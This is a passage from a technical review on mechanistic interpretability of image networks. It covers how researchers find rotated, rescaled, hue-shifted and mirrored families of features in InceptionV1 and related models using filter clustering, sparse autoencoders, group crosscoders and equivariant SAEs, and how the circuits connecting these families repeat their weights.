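The finding is compatible with exact copies. V1 could contain the same functions at every angle but in different proportions, say mostly one function near 90 degrees and a wider mixture elsewhere. Neurons near 90 degrees would then be more alike as a group, even if each had an exact copy at another angle. The finding does contradict the assumption that the population looks the same at every angle. A researcher can test this assumption for a fitted model by trying to predict each neuron's original preferred angle from its aligned embedding.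 If the prediction beats chance on neurons withheld from training, either the mix of functions depends on the angle or the alignment has not fully removed the angle.

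## Finding families of features in image networks

Transformed copies of a feature should be easier to find in an image network than in V1, because researchers can read every weight and compute every unit's response to as many images as they like, without noise. They began by looking through units by hand, and have since tried clustering the weights and learning dictionaries of features that take the transformations into account.

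### Families found by hand

Olah and colleagues looked through the units of InceptionV1 and grouped those that seemed to be transformed versions of one another. They report finding at least some such families in every network trained on natural images that they have studied. Their examples fall under these transformations:

| Transformation | Examples | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Detectors of curves, lines, edges, hatched texture, fine texture beside coarse | Mostly early layers |
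| Change of size | Circle detectors | Small circles in early layers, large ones in later layers |
| Change of hue | Units for one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | Units for one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other | Early layers |
| Left-right reflection | Dog snouts, S-shaped curves, a human beside an animal | Middle layers |
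| Looser variations | Short and long snouts, human and dog versions of one feature | No particular layer given |

Changes of size form a group, since two enlargements in a row make a larger enlargement and shrinking undoes an enlargement. The group is infinite, but a network has only a few sizes of circle detector. If we double the size of the image, there is no larger detector for the circles that the largest one used to detect, so equivariance has to fail at the ends of the range. The copies are also usually in different layers, which may differ in grid spacing and typical activation strength, so correlation is a safer measure for this family than squared error.

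Hue is circular, like angle. We test a hue family by shifting every hue in the image by the same amount and checking whether the next unit in the family responds in place of the first.

A full set of rotated curve detectors already contains its own reflections, because the mirror image of a simple curve is the same curve at another angle. But rotating an S never produces its mirror image, so S-curve detectors come in mirror-image pairs. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right pairs become more common, probably because photographs show dogs, for example, facing either way but rarely upside down.

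The looser variations don't fit the formula $f_g(x) = f(g^{-1}x)$, because there is no operation that lengthens the snout in any image and that we can repeat and undo. Without a $g$ to apply to the test images, we can't run the rotation test on these units. We can compare their responses to matched photographs of short-snouted and long-snouted dogs, but this gives weaker evidence because the photographs will differ in other ways too. Olah and colleagues also mention units in a network trained on photographs of places that respond most strongly to different camera perspectives.

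Sorting features by eye is open to wishful thinking, so Olah and colleagues tried to check their catalogue with a prediction. They trained a network roughly like InceptionV1 in which half the units were built with 16 rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 are real, similar features should appear in the half with copies. They found counterparts of the detectors for curves, object boundaries, oriented fur and divots (sharp curves that stick out). The network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, and Olah and colleagues again judged the resemblance by eye. This is some evidence that they identified the right kinds of feature, but it doesn't show how exact the copies in InceptionV1 are.

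### Clustering the filters

Filters are easier to compare automatically than whole units, especially in *depthwise-separable* networks. In an ordinary convolutional layer, each output channel has a separate filter for every input channel, so 64 inputs and 128 outputs need 8,192 filters. A depthwise layer has one filter $K_j$ for each input channel $X_j$, and a second step mixes the filtered channels:

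$$Y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j),$$

where $*$ is convolution. With 64 inputs there are only 64 filters.

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected over a million trained depthwise filters for each of two sizes, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels. They subtracted each filter's mean, scaled it to length 1, and trained an autoencoder to compress it into a single number between 0 and 1. Decoding 500 evenly spaced numbers gave a continuous series of filters, which they divided by eye into ten labelled stretches. (Another passage in the paper counts eight main classes.)

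Most of the shapes were familiar from models of early vision. Some resembled a *difference of Gaussians* (DoG), a bright spot with a dark surround or the reverse. Others resembled the first and second derivatives of a DoG, which respond to edges and bars. The exception was a cross, and Babaiee and colleagues don't know its exact formula. In ConvNeXt V2, a recent convolutional network, crosses became more frequent in deeper layers and made up almost all the common patterns in the last layer.

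To measure how many filters the series covers, they looked for the decoded filter closest to each trained one, and counted the trained filter as classified if the cosine dissimilarity was below a threshold. For 7 × 7 filters the threshold was 0.3. The share of classified filters varied a lot between networks:

| Network | Filters classified |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 tiny, trained on the larger ImageNet-22k | 98% |
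| ConvNeXt tiny | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 huge, trained on ImageNet-1k | 82% |
| HorNet tiny | 81% |
| MogaNet small | 79% |
| ConvMixer | 57% |

The dissimilarity threshold of 0.3 allows a cosine similarity as low as 0.7, so the template may account for as little as $0.7^2 = 49$ per cent of the variation in a filter's weights. Filters with random independent weights would hardly ever match even this well, because their cosine similarity to a fixed template has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{48} \approx 0.14$. But trained filters are smoother than these and often strongest near the centre, so random smooth filters would be a fairer baseline.

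#### Eight filters

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2024), by the same group, proposed that such filters are general, and do not become specialised for particular classes in deeper layers. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025), the group reduced the set to eight. They replaced every trained filter $y$ with the closest filter of the form $ax + b$, where $x$ is a template with mean 0 and length 1. The best values are $a = \langle x, y\rangle$ and $b = \bar y$, the mean of $y$. To choose the templates, they started with 50 decoded filters and repeatedly removed the one whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy on ImageNet, without any retraining, was:

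| Templates | ConvNeXt V2 tiny | ConvNeXt V2 huge | HorNet tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filters | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50, evenly spaced | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10, evenly spaced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8, from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8, random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The search used only ConvNeXt V2 tiny. HorNet has a substantially different design, so the result for HorNet is good evidence that the eight shapes are not specific to one network.

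Babaiee and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with the eight filters frozen, apart from the constant $b$. ConvNeXt V2 tiny reached 82.7 per cent, against 82.5 per cent with ordinary training. This shows that eight shapes are enough, but not that ordinary networks converge on them, since a network might do equally well with filters it would never have learned. Training with eight arbitrary smooth filters would help distinguish the two claims. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced the learned shapes in ConvNeXt-type networks with idealised filters from scale-space theory, the mathematics of smoothing images by different amounts. The results were almost as good as with fully learned filters.

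The eight shapes form fewer than eight families, because some differ mainly by a rotation. Two are first derivatives of a Gaussian, one horizontal and one vertical, so they differ by a quarter turn. A third shape has a weight of −0.23 at the centre and 0.94 at the pixel below it. A fourth has −0.46 at the centre and 0.85 at the pixel to the right, so it looks like an inexact copy of the third turned by 90 degrees. A filter and its negative also count as the same shape under the formula, since $a$ can be negative.

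There are no templates for edges at other angles, and in principle the network doesn't need any. If $G$ is a Gaussian, its derivative in the direction $\theta$ is

$$\partial_\theta G = \cos\theta\,\partial_x G + \sin\theta\,\partial_y G,$$

so the mixing step can build an edge detector at any angle from the horizontal and vertical ones, provided that two input channels carry the same map.

More importantly, two units with the same filter are usually not copies. One may detect an edge in a map of curves, and the other an edge in a map of fur. Like neurons that all normalize their responses, they share only one step of their processing. Clustering filters can therefore show which operations a network repeats, but it gives little evidence about which features belong to a family.

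### How superposition hides members of a family

Hand sorting works on single units, so it misses any feature that the layer stores as a direction across several units. Take a pattern at three angles, 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a layer with only two units, whose activations (before the step that sets negative values to zero) are:

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 |
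| 240° | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The layer contains three perfect copies of one detector, for patterns at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each copy is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of the layer's two units. For example, if we multiply unit 1 by −0.5 and unit 2 by −0.87 and add the results, we get 1 for the pattern at 240 degrees and −0.5 for the other two. The other two patterns have directions with exactly the same property. These copies are hard to recognize from the individual units, which aren't copies of each other. Unit 1 looks like the detector for 0 degrees and unit 2 like a slightly weaker copy for 120 degrees, so the copy for 240 degrees seems to be missing.

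This storage works only if the patterns rarely occur together. When the patterns at 0 and 120 degrees are both present, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and projecting that sum onto either direction gives 0.5 instead of 1.

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1 to look for such directions. In layer 3b, some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles that no unit had covered, filling several gaps in the family. Gorton tested them with the same drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used to test the units.

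Superposition can also make a unit look like a faulty copy. Unit 359 in layer 3b responds to curves at two very different angles, so it fails the rotation test unless some other unit combines two curves in the same way. The autoencoder split it mainly into a curve detector for each angle and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had produced this double detector by mistake, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the double detector's maximum activation fell and those of the single detectors rose. Another unit, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur at the same angle.

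Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and gives examples of features rather than a systematic count. The experiment with unit 359 shows that the members of a family depend partly on the autoencoder's settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists duplicated features, split features and instability between random seeds as known problems of sparse autoencoders. Duplication can make a family seem to have an extra member, and splitting can hide one. Gorton also mentions some evidence in later work that curve features form a continuum. If they do, the number of detectors may mainly reflect the size of the dictionary. So it makes sense to train several autoencoders with different seeds and keep only the members that reappear.

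A search can also cover too little of the network. InceptionV1 divides its later layers into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and training on all the branches of layer 3b together showed that a feature can spread across them. Even the feature most concentrated on the branch with 5 × 5 filters had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there. Gorton had at first trained on one branch at a time, assuming that each feature would stay within a branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so this error matters less for them than for most. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of superposition across layers.

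### Group crosscoders

With an ordinary SAE, the researcher has to work out which features are rotations of each other. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, makes the transformations part of the dictionary. A *crosscoder* is a kind of SAE in which each feature has a direction in each of several sets of activations, for example several layers. In a group crosscoder, the sets are one layer's responses to transformed versions of the same image.

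Gorton used layer 3b of InceptionV1 and a group of 32 transformations, namely 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees and their 16 mirror images. The method works as follows:

1. Choose ten positions in the image, favouring those where the layer responds strongly. They must lie inside a circle, to avoid the edges when the image turns.
2. Apply all 32 transformations to the image and record the layer's activations $a(gx)$ at the corresponding position each time.
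3. Compute the strengths of the features from the untransformed image alone, as $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W a(x) + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero.
4. Predict all 32 sets of activations from these strengths:

$$a(gx) \approx b_g + \sum_i s_i\, d_{i,g}.$$

Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on the strengths. Each feature has a learned dictionary vector $d_i$ made of 32 blocks, where block $d_{i,g}$ describes how the layer responds to the feature's pattern after the transformation $g$.

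To compare two features, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one of them in every way that corresponds to a transformation and keeps the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\, \cos(d_i,\, g\,d_j).$$

Each block moves as a unit, and the numbers inside it stay in order. This is the same idea as sliding a V1 neuron's table of readout weights along the angle axis.

#### An example with four rotations

T, R, B and L are the four bar detectors from the introduction, named for the top, right, bottom and left. Unit H detects horizontal lines through the middle, V detects vertical ones, and M detects stripes at any angle. In the table, the units named have an activation of 1 and all others have 0. Rotations are clockwise.

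| Feature | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bar along the top | T | R | B | L |
| 2: bar along the right | R | B | L | T |
| 3: horizontal line | H | V | H | V |
| 4: striped bar along the bottom | B + M | L + M | T + M | R + M |

As they stand, features 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0, because none of their blocks agree. If we move the blocks of feature 2 one place to the right, with the last wrapping around to the front, we get exactly feature 1, and the similarity is 1. Feature 3 has no active units in common with feature 1, so no shift helps. Moving the blocks of feature 4 by two places lines up the bars but leaves the stripes, and the similarity is

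$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4}\,\sqrt{8}} \approx 0.71.$$

We can also compare the blocks within one feature to find its symmetry. The four blocks of feature 1 are all different, so its pattern repeats only after a full turn. Feature 3 has the same block at 0 and 180 degrees, so its pattern repeats after half a turn. Gorton found the same contrast between curve and line features in layer 3b.

Gorton's printed rule for reflections can't be right, because two flips must restore the original vector and applying the rule twice doesn't. With the blocks in the order that Gorton gives, a flip should swap the rotated half with the mirrored half and reverse the direction of both, but the printed rule reverses only one. The error wouldn't affect curves and lines, since a rotation already matches them to their mirror images, but a program that follows the rule could miss mirror-image pairs such as S-curve detectors.

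#### What a high similarity means

Suppose feature 1 detects a pattern $p$ and feature 2 detects $hp$, the same pattern after a rotation $h$. The block of feature 2 for rotation $g$ and the block of feature 1 for rotation $gh$ both describe the response to $ghp$. The two features' vectors therefore match after a shift, even if the layer responds to $p$ and $hp$ in completely different ways.

A similarity near 1 means that two features represent transformed versions of the same pattern. It doesn't guarantee that their strengths agree on other images, as $f_g(x) = f(g^{-1}x)$ requires, so we still have to run the rotation test on the strengths. Gorton describes an earlier approach similar to this test, but gives no results from it. The approach records an SAE feature's activation on every image in every orientation and compares the resulting lists, which become so long that they are difficult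 to analyse.

The evidence for group crosscoders comes from one layer, and most of it is visual. Gorton used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to plot the features in two dimensions according to $S_{ij}$. The features formed separate clusters that largely matched the families researchers had already found by hand. Some clusters had an internal order, such as one that ran from angular corners to rounded divots. In a similar plot of ordinary SAE features, the families were harder to tell apart.

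But the map of SAE features used plain cosine similarity, which treats a curve at 0 degrees and a curve at 90 degrees as different, while the other map used $S_{ij}$, which ignores the angle. We would therefore expect clearer families from $S_{ij}$ whichever dictionary is better. As in V1, the ARI between fits with different seeds would be a better test than a map.

### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

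A group crosscoder learns a separate block for every feature and every transformation. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, assume instead that a transformation of the image has the same linear effect on all features. If $M_g$ is a matrix that describes this effect, then

$$a(gx) \approx M_g\,a(x) \approx \sum_i s_i(x)\, M_g d_i.$$

When an image is rotated, the strengths $s_i$ stay the same and only the directions change. One feature therefore represents a whole orbit, which consists of the reference version $d_i$ and its copies $M_g d_i$.

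For rotations by quarter turns, a single matrix $M$ is enough, because two quarter turns have the effect $M^2$ and three have $M^3$. Erdogan and Lucic learn $M$ by minimising $\lVert a(g^p x) - M^p a(x)\rVert^2$ over images $x$ and numbers of turns $p$. They add a second matrix if the group also includes flips. For the four bar detectors, $M$ would pass each response on to the next unit. But $M$ can be any matrix, so the method also works for layers like the earlier one with units $a + b$ and $a - b$, where no unit has a copy.

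Separately, they train an SAE with an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ whose strengths should not depend on the rotation. They tried three losses:

- The *canonical* loss, $\lVert a(x) - D(E(a(gx)))\rVert^2$, requires the SAE to reconstruct the upright image's activations from those of the rotated one.
- The *latent* loss reconstructs only upright images, and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert E(a(x)) - E(a(gx))\rVert^2$ on differences between the strengths.
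- The *output* loss also reconstructs only upright images, but penalises differences between the reconstructions, $\lambda\lVert D(E(a(x))) - D(E(a(gx)))\rVert^2$.

#### Results with known features

In a toy model, Erdogan and Lucic built 16-dimensional activations from 8 to 32 known features and rotated them with a known matrix. With few features, the methods performed similarly. As the number grew and the features began to interfere, the equivariant SAEs recovered the true directions better than alternatives including ordinary SAEs and a group crosscoder. They also detected more reliably which features were present, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

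The toy data satisfied the method's assumption exactly, so the result shows what happens when the assumption is true but not how often it is true. In a version with 32 features and randomly chosen reference orientations, recovery was far from perfect, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between learned and true directions.

#### How well one matrix describes a rotation

The assumption is easy to check in real networks. Erdogan and Lucic measured how much of the variance in the rotated images' activations $M$ explains, and compared it with simply assuming that rotation changes nothing. For quarter turns they found:

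| Images | Network | No change assumed | Learned matrix | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Small convolutional network | 0.18 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Simple shapes | Small fully connected network | 0.67 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Simple shapes | Vision transformer | 0.95 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Galaxies | ConvNeXt | 0.91 | 0.94 | 37% |
| Blood cells | Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.88 | 48% |

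Erdogan and Lucic report that a learned matrix explains more than 97 per cent of the variance, but this figure applies only to the simple shapes. The "no change" assumption leaves some of the variance unexplained, and the last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of that remainder that the matrix explains. This share is nearly 100 per cent for the two small networks, which Erdogan and Lucic trained on rotated images. For the large pretrained networks it ranges from 37 to 62 per cent, so a single matrix leaves much of the effect of rotation unexplained.

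#### Better probes, worse reconstructions

To test whether the features are useful, Erdogan and Lucic trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of the image from a few of the SAE's features or from its reconstruction. For the shapes, they used 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain shape appears in the top left corner at a certain angle. Equivariant SAEs scored higher than ordinary SAEs and archetypal SAEs (which build their features from real activations) in all but one of the 80 comparisons in the paper's detailed tables.

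Equivariant SAEs had a small advantage on questions that left out position and angle, and a large one on questions that included them. With 16 probe features, eight active SAE features and flips included, the best equivariant SAE scored 0.86 on questions about shape alone, against 0.85 for the best alternative. On questions about shape, position and angle together, it scored 0.62, against 0.45 for the best alternative.

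Part of the large gap may come from extra information about the rotation. The strengths of an equivariant SAE don't contain the image's rotation, so someone has to supply $p$ before $M^p$ can turn the reconstruction back. Erdogan and Lucic describe no step that infers $p$ from the activations. If the probes received reconstructions made with the correct $p$, they had information about the angle that the other SAEs had to store in their features.

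The results on galaxies and blood cells don't have this problem, because the labels don't depend on orientation and the probes used only the features. Equivariant SAEs gave the best probes there too. The canonical and output losses worked best for galaxies and the latent loss for blood cells, so none of the three losses is an obvious default.

Their reconstructions were usually worse than those of ordinary SAEs, although for the two small networks they were often better. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction error can be a misleading measure of how useful the features are. The discrepancy probably arises because invariant strengths lose the angle of a pattern. If the reference images already contain the same pattern at four equally common angles, the encoder cannot distinguish an upright image from a rotated one, so the best the decoder can do is output the average of the four activations.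 For the bar detectors, this average leaves three quarters of the squared length unexplained. But a probe for the type of galaxy doesn't need the angle, and may do better without it.

This also limits the method's use for finding families. It relies on each orbit having a reference orientation, and galaxies have none. Curves in photographs pose a similar problem, because an upright photograph contains curves at every angle.

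This comparison is only between dictionaries. Erdogan and Lucic report that probes on the network's raw activations often do better than probes on any SAE, although for galaxies the equivariant SAEs did as well when the probes could use more features. So equivariant SAEs are worth using to understand a network, but they are not the best choice when the only goal is an accurate classifier.

### Choosing a method

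Inspection by hand is still the best way to start on an early layer with a few hundred units. It doesn't require training a model, and it is the only one of these methods that can find a family when the transformation isn't known in advance. For example, nobody would have thought to include changes in snout length in a group of transformations. Inspection becomes impractical in large networks and unreliable where single units respond to several unrelated things.

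Clustering filters is a suitable way to find out which operations a depthwise-separable network repeats. Babaiee and colleagues saw no comparable patterns in the filters of the ordinary convolutional networks they examined.

If superposition is likely but the transformation is uncertain, an ordinary SAE is the safest choice because it doesn't assume a particular group of transformations. We can then run the rotation test on its features for as many transformations as we like.

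A group crosscoder works better when the group is known and small and we want to see each feature's own symmetry. It lets each feature change in its own way, which matters if one matrix shared by all features fits poorly. However, it needs many more weights. Layer 3b has 480 channels, so a dictionary of 3,840 features needs about 1.8 million decoder weights for one orientation and 59 million for 32. An equivariant SAE with the same number of features needs about 2.3 million, including two matrices for rotations and flips.

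Before choosing an equivariant SAE, it is worth fitting the matrix alone, which takes little compute, and comparing it with the assumption of no change. If the matrix explains most of what that assumption leaves unexplained and the images have a natural upright orientation, the method gives one feature per orbit directly. If it explains only a third or a half, as in the large networks above, the supposed copies $M_g d_i$ may differ considerably from the directions the network uses. A researcher can check this by comparing each $M_g d_i$ with the features of an ordinary SAE trained on the same layer.

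## Reading the circuits that use a family

A *circuit* is a set of units and the weights that connect them, studied as one mechanism. A unit in a later layer can have hundreds of inputs, each with its own small grid of weights. If some of those inputs form a family, many of the weights are repeats, and we only need to understand each distinct set once.

We can only interpret a weight if we know what the units at both ends respond to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, gives this as the reason researchers often look at the weights of the first layer, which connect to pixels, but rarely at those of later layers. He estimates that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. Most of the known circuits between families therefore come from early layers.

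### How the weights repeat

Because of weight sharing, shifting two connected units of a convolutional network by the same amount leaves the weight between them unchanged. Olah and colleagues found that something similar holds approximately in InceptionV1 for rotation and other transformations, although nothing in the design of the network requires it. If $T$ takes each unit to its transformed copy, then

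$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

For example, if a detector of horizontal edges excites a detector of horizontal lines with a weight of 0.8, the detector of vertical edges should excite the detector of vertical lines with the same weight.

Between two channels, $W$ is a whole filter, or *kernel*, which has to turn as well, as in the rotation-equivariant network of Ecker and colleagues. If $u$ is the position of the input relative to the centre of the later unit, and $R$ rotates positions, the full rule is

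$$W_{T(a)\to T(b)}(Ru) = W_{a\to b}(u).$$

Two detectors in InceptionV1 show why the positions matter. One responds to small circles and the other to lines that diverge from a point, and both get their input from early line detectors. In a simplified version with only horizontal and vertical lines, the circle unit has a weight of 1 for horizontal lines above and below its centre, and for vertical lines to the left and right. The diverging-line unit has a weight of 1 for horizontal lines to the left and right, and for vertical lines above and below. Both satisfy the rule. Summing each kernel over its positions would give both units a total weight of 2 for each kind of line, and we could not tell them apart.

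The rule is enough to make the later units a family. Suppose rotating the image from $x$ to $gx$ makes unit $T(a)$ respond as unit $a$ did before. Leaving out positions, the input to the later unit $T(b)$ is then

$$\sum_a W_{T(a)\to T(b)}\,r_{T(a)}(gx) = \sum_a W_{a\to b}\,r_a(x),$$

where $r_a$ is the response of unit $a$. The right-hand side is the input that $b$ received from the original image, so if the two units also have the same bias (the constant added to the input), they respond equally.

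Two units can be exact copies even if their weights don't match. If the responses of four earlier units always added up to 10, raising a later unit's weights from all four by 0.1 and lowering its bias by 1 would leave its responses unchanged. An irregular weight therefore matters only if it changes the later unit's responses to images the network is likely to receive.

### Three kinds of circuit

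How much the rule saves depends on which side of the circuit has rotated copies. The table gives the number of kernels for $n$ angles.

| Circuit | Which units have copies | Kernels in total | Kernels to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant to equivariant | Only the later ones | $n$ | 1 |
| Equivariant to invariant | Only the earlier ones | $n$ | 1 |
| Equivariant to equivariant | Both | $n^2$ | $n$ |

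If ten early curve detectors connected to ten late ones through 5 × 5 kernels, we would have to read 250 weights instead of 2,500.

#### Invariant to equivariant

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports fifteen units in layer 3a of InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. Olah and colleagues summarise their inputs as two weighted combinations of units in the previous layer, one for fine texture and one for coarse, neither with a preferred angle. The fine-texture combination excites each detector on one side, and the coarse-texture combination excites it on the other. Each combination connects to the detector through a kernel of spatial weights. The two kernels rotate together from one detector to the next, so a single pair, rotated, explains all fifteen units.

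The same kind of circuit also produces the mirror-image pairs of units that detect a human beside an animal. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where the human should be and inhibit it on the other side. Other units, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. Swapping left and right in one unit's weights gives the weights of the other unit in the pair.

#### Equivariant to invariant

A circle detector gets input from curve detectors at many angles, each placed where its curve would lie on the rim. In InceptionV1, small curve detectors build a small circle detector in layer 3a, and larger ones build a large circle detector in layer 4a. Similarly, detectors of a colour contrast, with green on one side and purple on the other, combine into units that respond to green surrounded by purple or purple surrounded by green. Olah and colleagues point out that the weights in this colour circuit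 have the same pattern as those of the high-low frequency detectors, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) provides separate evidence on circles. Its method removes weights from a network while preserving one unit's responses to a chosen set of images, so the remaining weights show what those responses depend on. For one circle detector, arcs at different angles relied on different weights, but arcs of different sizes at the same angle relied on the same ones. We would expect this if the detector reads from rotated copies of one feature that each respond to a range of sizes, as InceptionV1's curve detectors do. In a control on another unit, which responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, the weights kept for two random halves of the same image collection largely overlapped, so the method is unlikely to separate weights by chance.

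InceptionV1 also combines its detectors of left-facing and right-facing dog heads into a detector of dog heads facing either way, using kernels that are mirror images of each other. Olah describes an experiment that removed the detector of right-facing heads and necks, after which the network misclassified animals facing right. His slides give no error rates, but the experiment shows that the network uses this member of the family to classify animals facing the direction we would expect, which we could not establish from the weights alone.

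#### Equivariant to equivariant

If both layers have rotated copies, the weights depend on the difference between the two units' angles. Each late curve detector gets excitation from the early curve detector at the same angle and inhibition from the one at the opposite angle. Both kernels are strongest along the curve's tangent at its midpoint, and they rotate with the curve.

Hue works the same way, with distance around the colour wheel in place of an angle. A unit that prefers one hue excites the unit for the same hue in the next layer and tends to inhibit those for slightly different hues. In Olah and colleagues' example, the weights between very different hues are close to zero.

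The connection from colour contrasts to lines combines two kinds of circuit. A colour change across the line excites a horizontal line detector, and a colour change along the line inhibits it. This makes sense because a line often separates two differently coloured surfaces. The weights depend on the angle between the contrast and the line, but not on which hues are involved. The circuit is therefore equivariant-to-equivariant for rotation and equivariant-to-invariant for hue.

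These examples show the symmetry at its clearest. Olah and colleagues say they chose the curve and hue units for their simple weights, and the curve detectors also for their even spacing. Other units, such as those that respond to a range of hues from yellow to red, have more complicated weights.

### A worked example with four angles

Take four early curve detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and four late ones at the same angles. Each late unit has a weight of 1 from the early unit at its own angle, −0.5 from the one at the opposite angle, and 0 from the other two. We can think of each number as the sum of a kernel over its positions. With one row for each late unit and one column for each early unit, the weights are

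$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & -0.5 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. Four weights therefore determine all 16 entries of the matrix: $w_0 = 1$, $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = -0.5$ and $w_3 = 0$, for angle differences of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

To see what such a matrix does to a pattern of activations, we can use the discrete Fourier transform, which writes any list of four numbers as a sum of a constant and waves. The matrix multiplies the wave that completes $m$ cycles in a full turn by

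$$\hat w_m = \sum_{d=0}^{3} w_d\, e^{-2\pi i m d/4} = 1 - 0.5\,(-1)^m.$$

This is 0.5 for even $m$ and 1.5 for odd $m$:

| Pattern over 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Meaning | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | All angles equally active | 0.5 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0° more active than 180° | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 90° more active than 270° | 1.5 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0° and 180° more active than 90° and 270° | 0.5 |

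The circuit therefore scales the part of the activity that distinguishes an angle from its opposite by three times as much as the uniform part. For example, if the early activations are 4, 2, 0 and 2, they consist of a uniform 2 plus the pattern 2, 0, −2, 0. The circuit turns the uniform part into 1 and the pattern into 3, 0, −3, 0, so the late units receive 4, 1, −2 and 1. The network then sets the negative value to zero. The most active detector is twice as active as its neighbours in the early layer and four times as active in the late layer.

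The last row of the table shows that if the early units respond equally to a curve and its opposite, the circuit doesn't help the late units tell them apart. In that case, the difference between that pair of angles and the other pair shrinks along with the uniform part.

These weights also remove echoes. An echo is an early curve detector's weak response to a curve turned by 180 degrees, and the early detectors in InceptionV1 have them. If the early activations are 4, 0, 1 and 0, where the 1 is an echo, the late units receive 3.5, 0, −1 and 0. After the negative value is set to zero, only the correct detector is active. This fits the observation that the detectors in layer 3b are cleaner than those in the two layers before it.

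### Curves as one continuous feature

If a family has members at every angle, the list of weights becomes a smooth function of the angle difference. The Fourier description still works, with one multiplier for each wave, or *harmonic*. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that InceptionV1's curve family is continuous in this way, and that the known curve detectors all read from a single *manifold*, here a closed loop of activations along which the angle of the curve varies.

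They found it with a *block-sparse featurizer*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose directions come in blocks. It approximates a layer's activations as

$$a \approx \sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g,$$

where $D_g$ is a block of directions, $z_g$ is a short list of strengths and $S$ contains only a few blocks at a time. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly a feature is present. The balance between its entries gives the version of the feature, such as the angle of a curve. On synthetic data built from known manifolds, the block-sparse featurizers recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each manifold, against about 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE. The data matched the method's assumptions, so the advantage on real activations may be smaller.

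Fel and colleagues ran InceptionV1 on drawings of curves at all angles. They found that one block of 16 directions stayed active at every angle, while each neuron or SAE feature covered only a narrow range. As the curve turned, the first three harmonics accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance in the block's output. They conclude that the separate curve features in an SAE are an artefact of the method rather than a property of the network.

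However, a family of separate detectors would produce similar harmonics. If $n$ evenly spaced units share a tuning curve, their joint activity also traces a closed loop as the curve in the image rotates, and the variance of each harmonic is proportional to the square of that harmonic's strength in the tuning curve. For a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, the first three harmonics would account for about 64, 28 and 7 per cent of the variance. Fel and colleagues report that their result is far from a random baseline, but the result for a family of ordinary curve detectors probably would be too. The harmonics therefore do not show whether the network represents curves as one continuous feature or as many separate ones.

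The weights to the next layer could provide better evidence. Fel and colleagues suggest that units whose preferred pattern repeats after 180 degrees take their input from the second harmonic, which is the same for a curve and that curve rotated by 180 degrees. If so, the weights from the curve block to those units should be large along the two dimensions of the second harmonic and small along the rest.

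### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors, then used the main ideas to write replacements from scratch. Rohin Shah summarises the circuit in the Alignment Newsletter. Gabor filters in the first layer feed rudimentary line detectors, which feed detectors for proper lines and early curves. These combine into the curve detectors of layer 3b. At each step, the earlier detectors have positive weights along the tangent of the shape being detected. Each kind of detector comes in several rotated copies with approximately the same wiring.

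Shah writes that these repeats reduce the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. Rotating a kernel through ten angles gives at most ten versions, or twenty with mirror images, so the symmetry of the ten curve detectors cannot account for the whole reduction. The estimate presumably includes other simplifications, but Shah doesn't explain the calculation.

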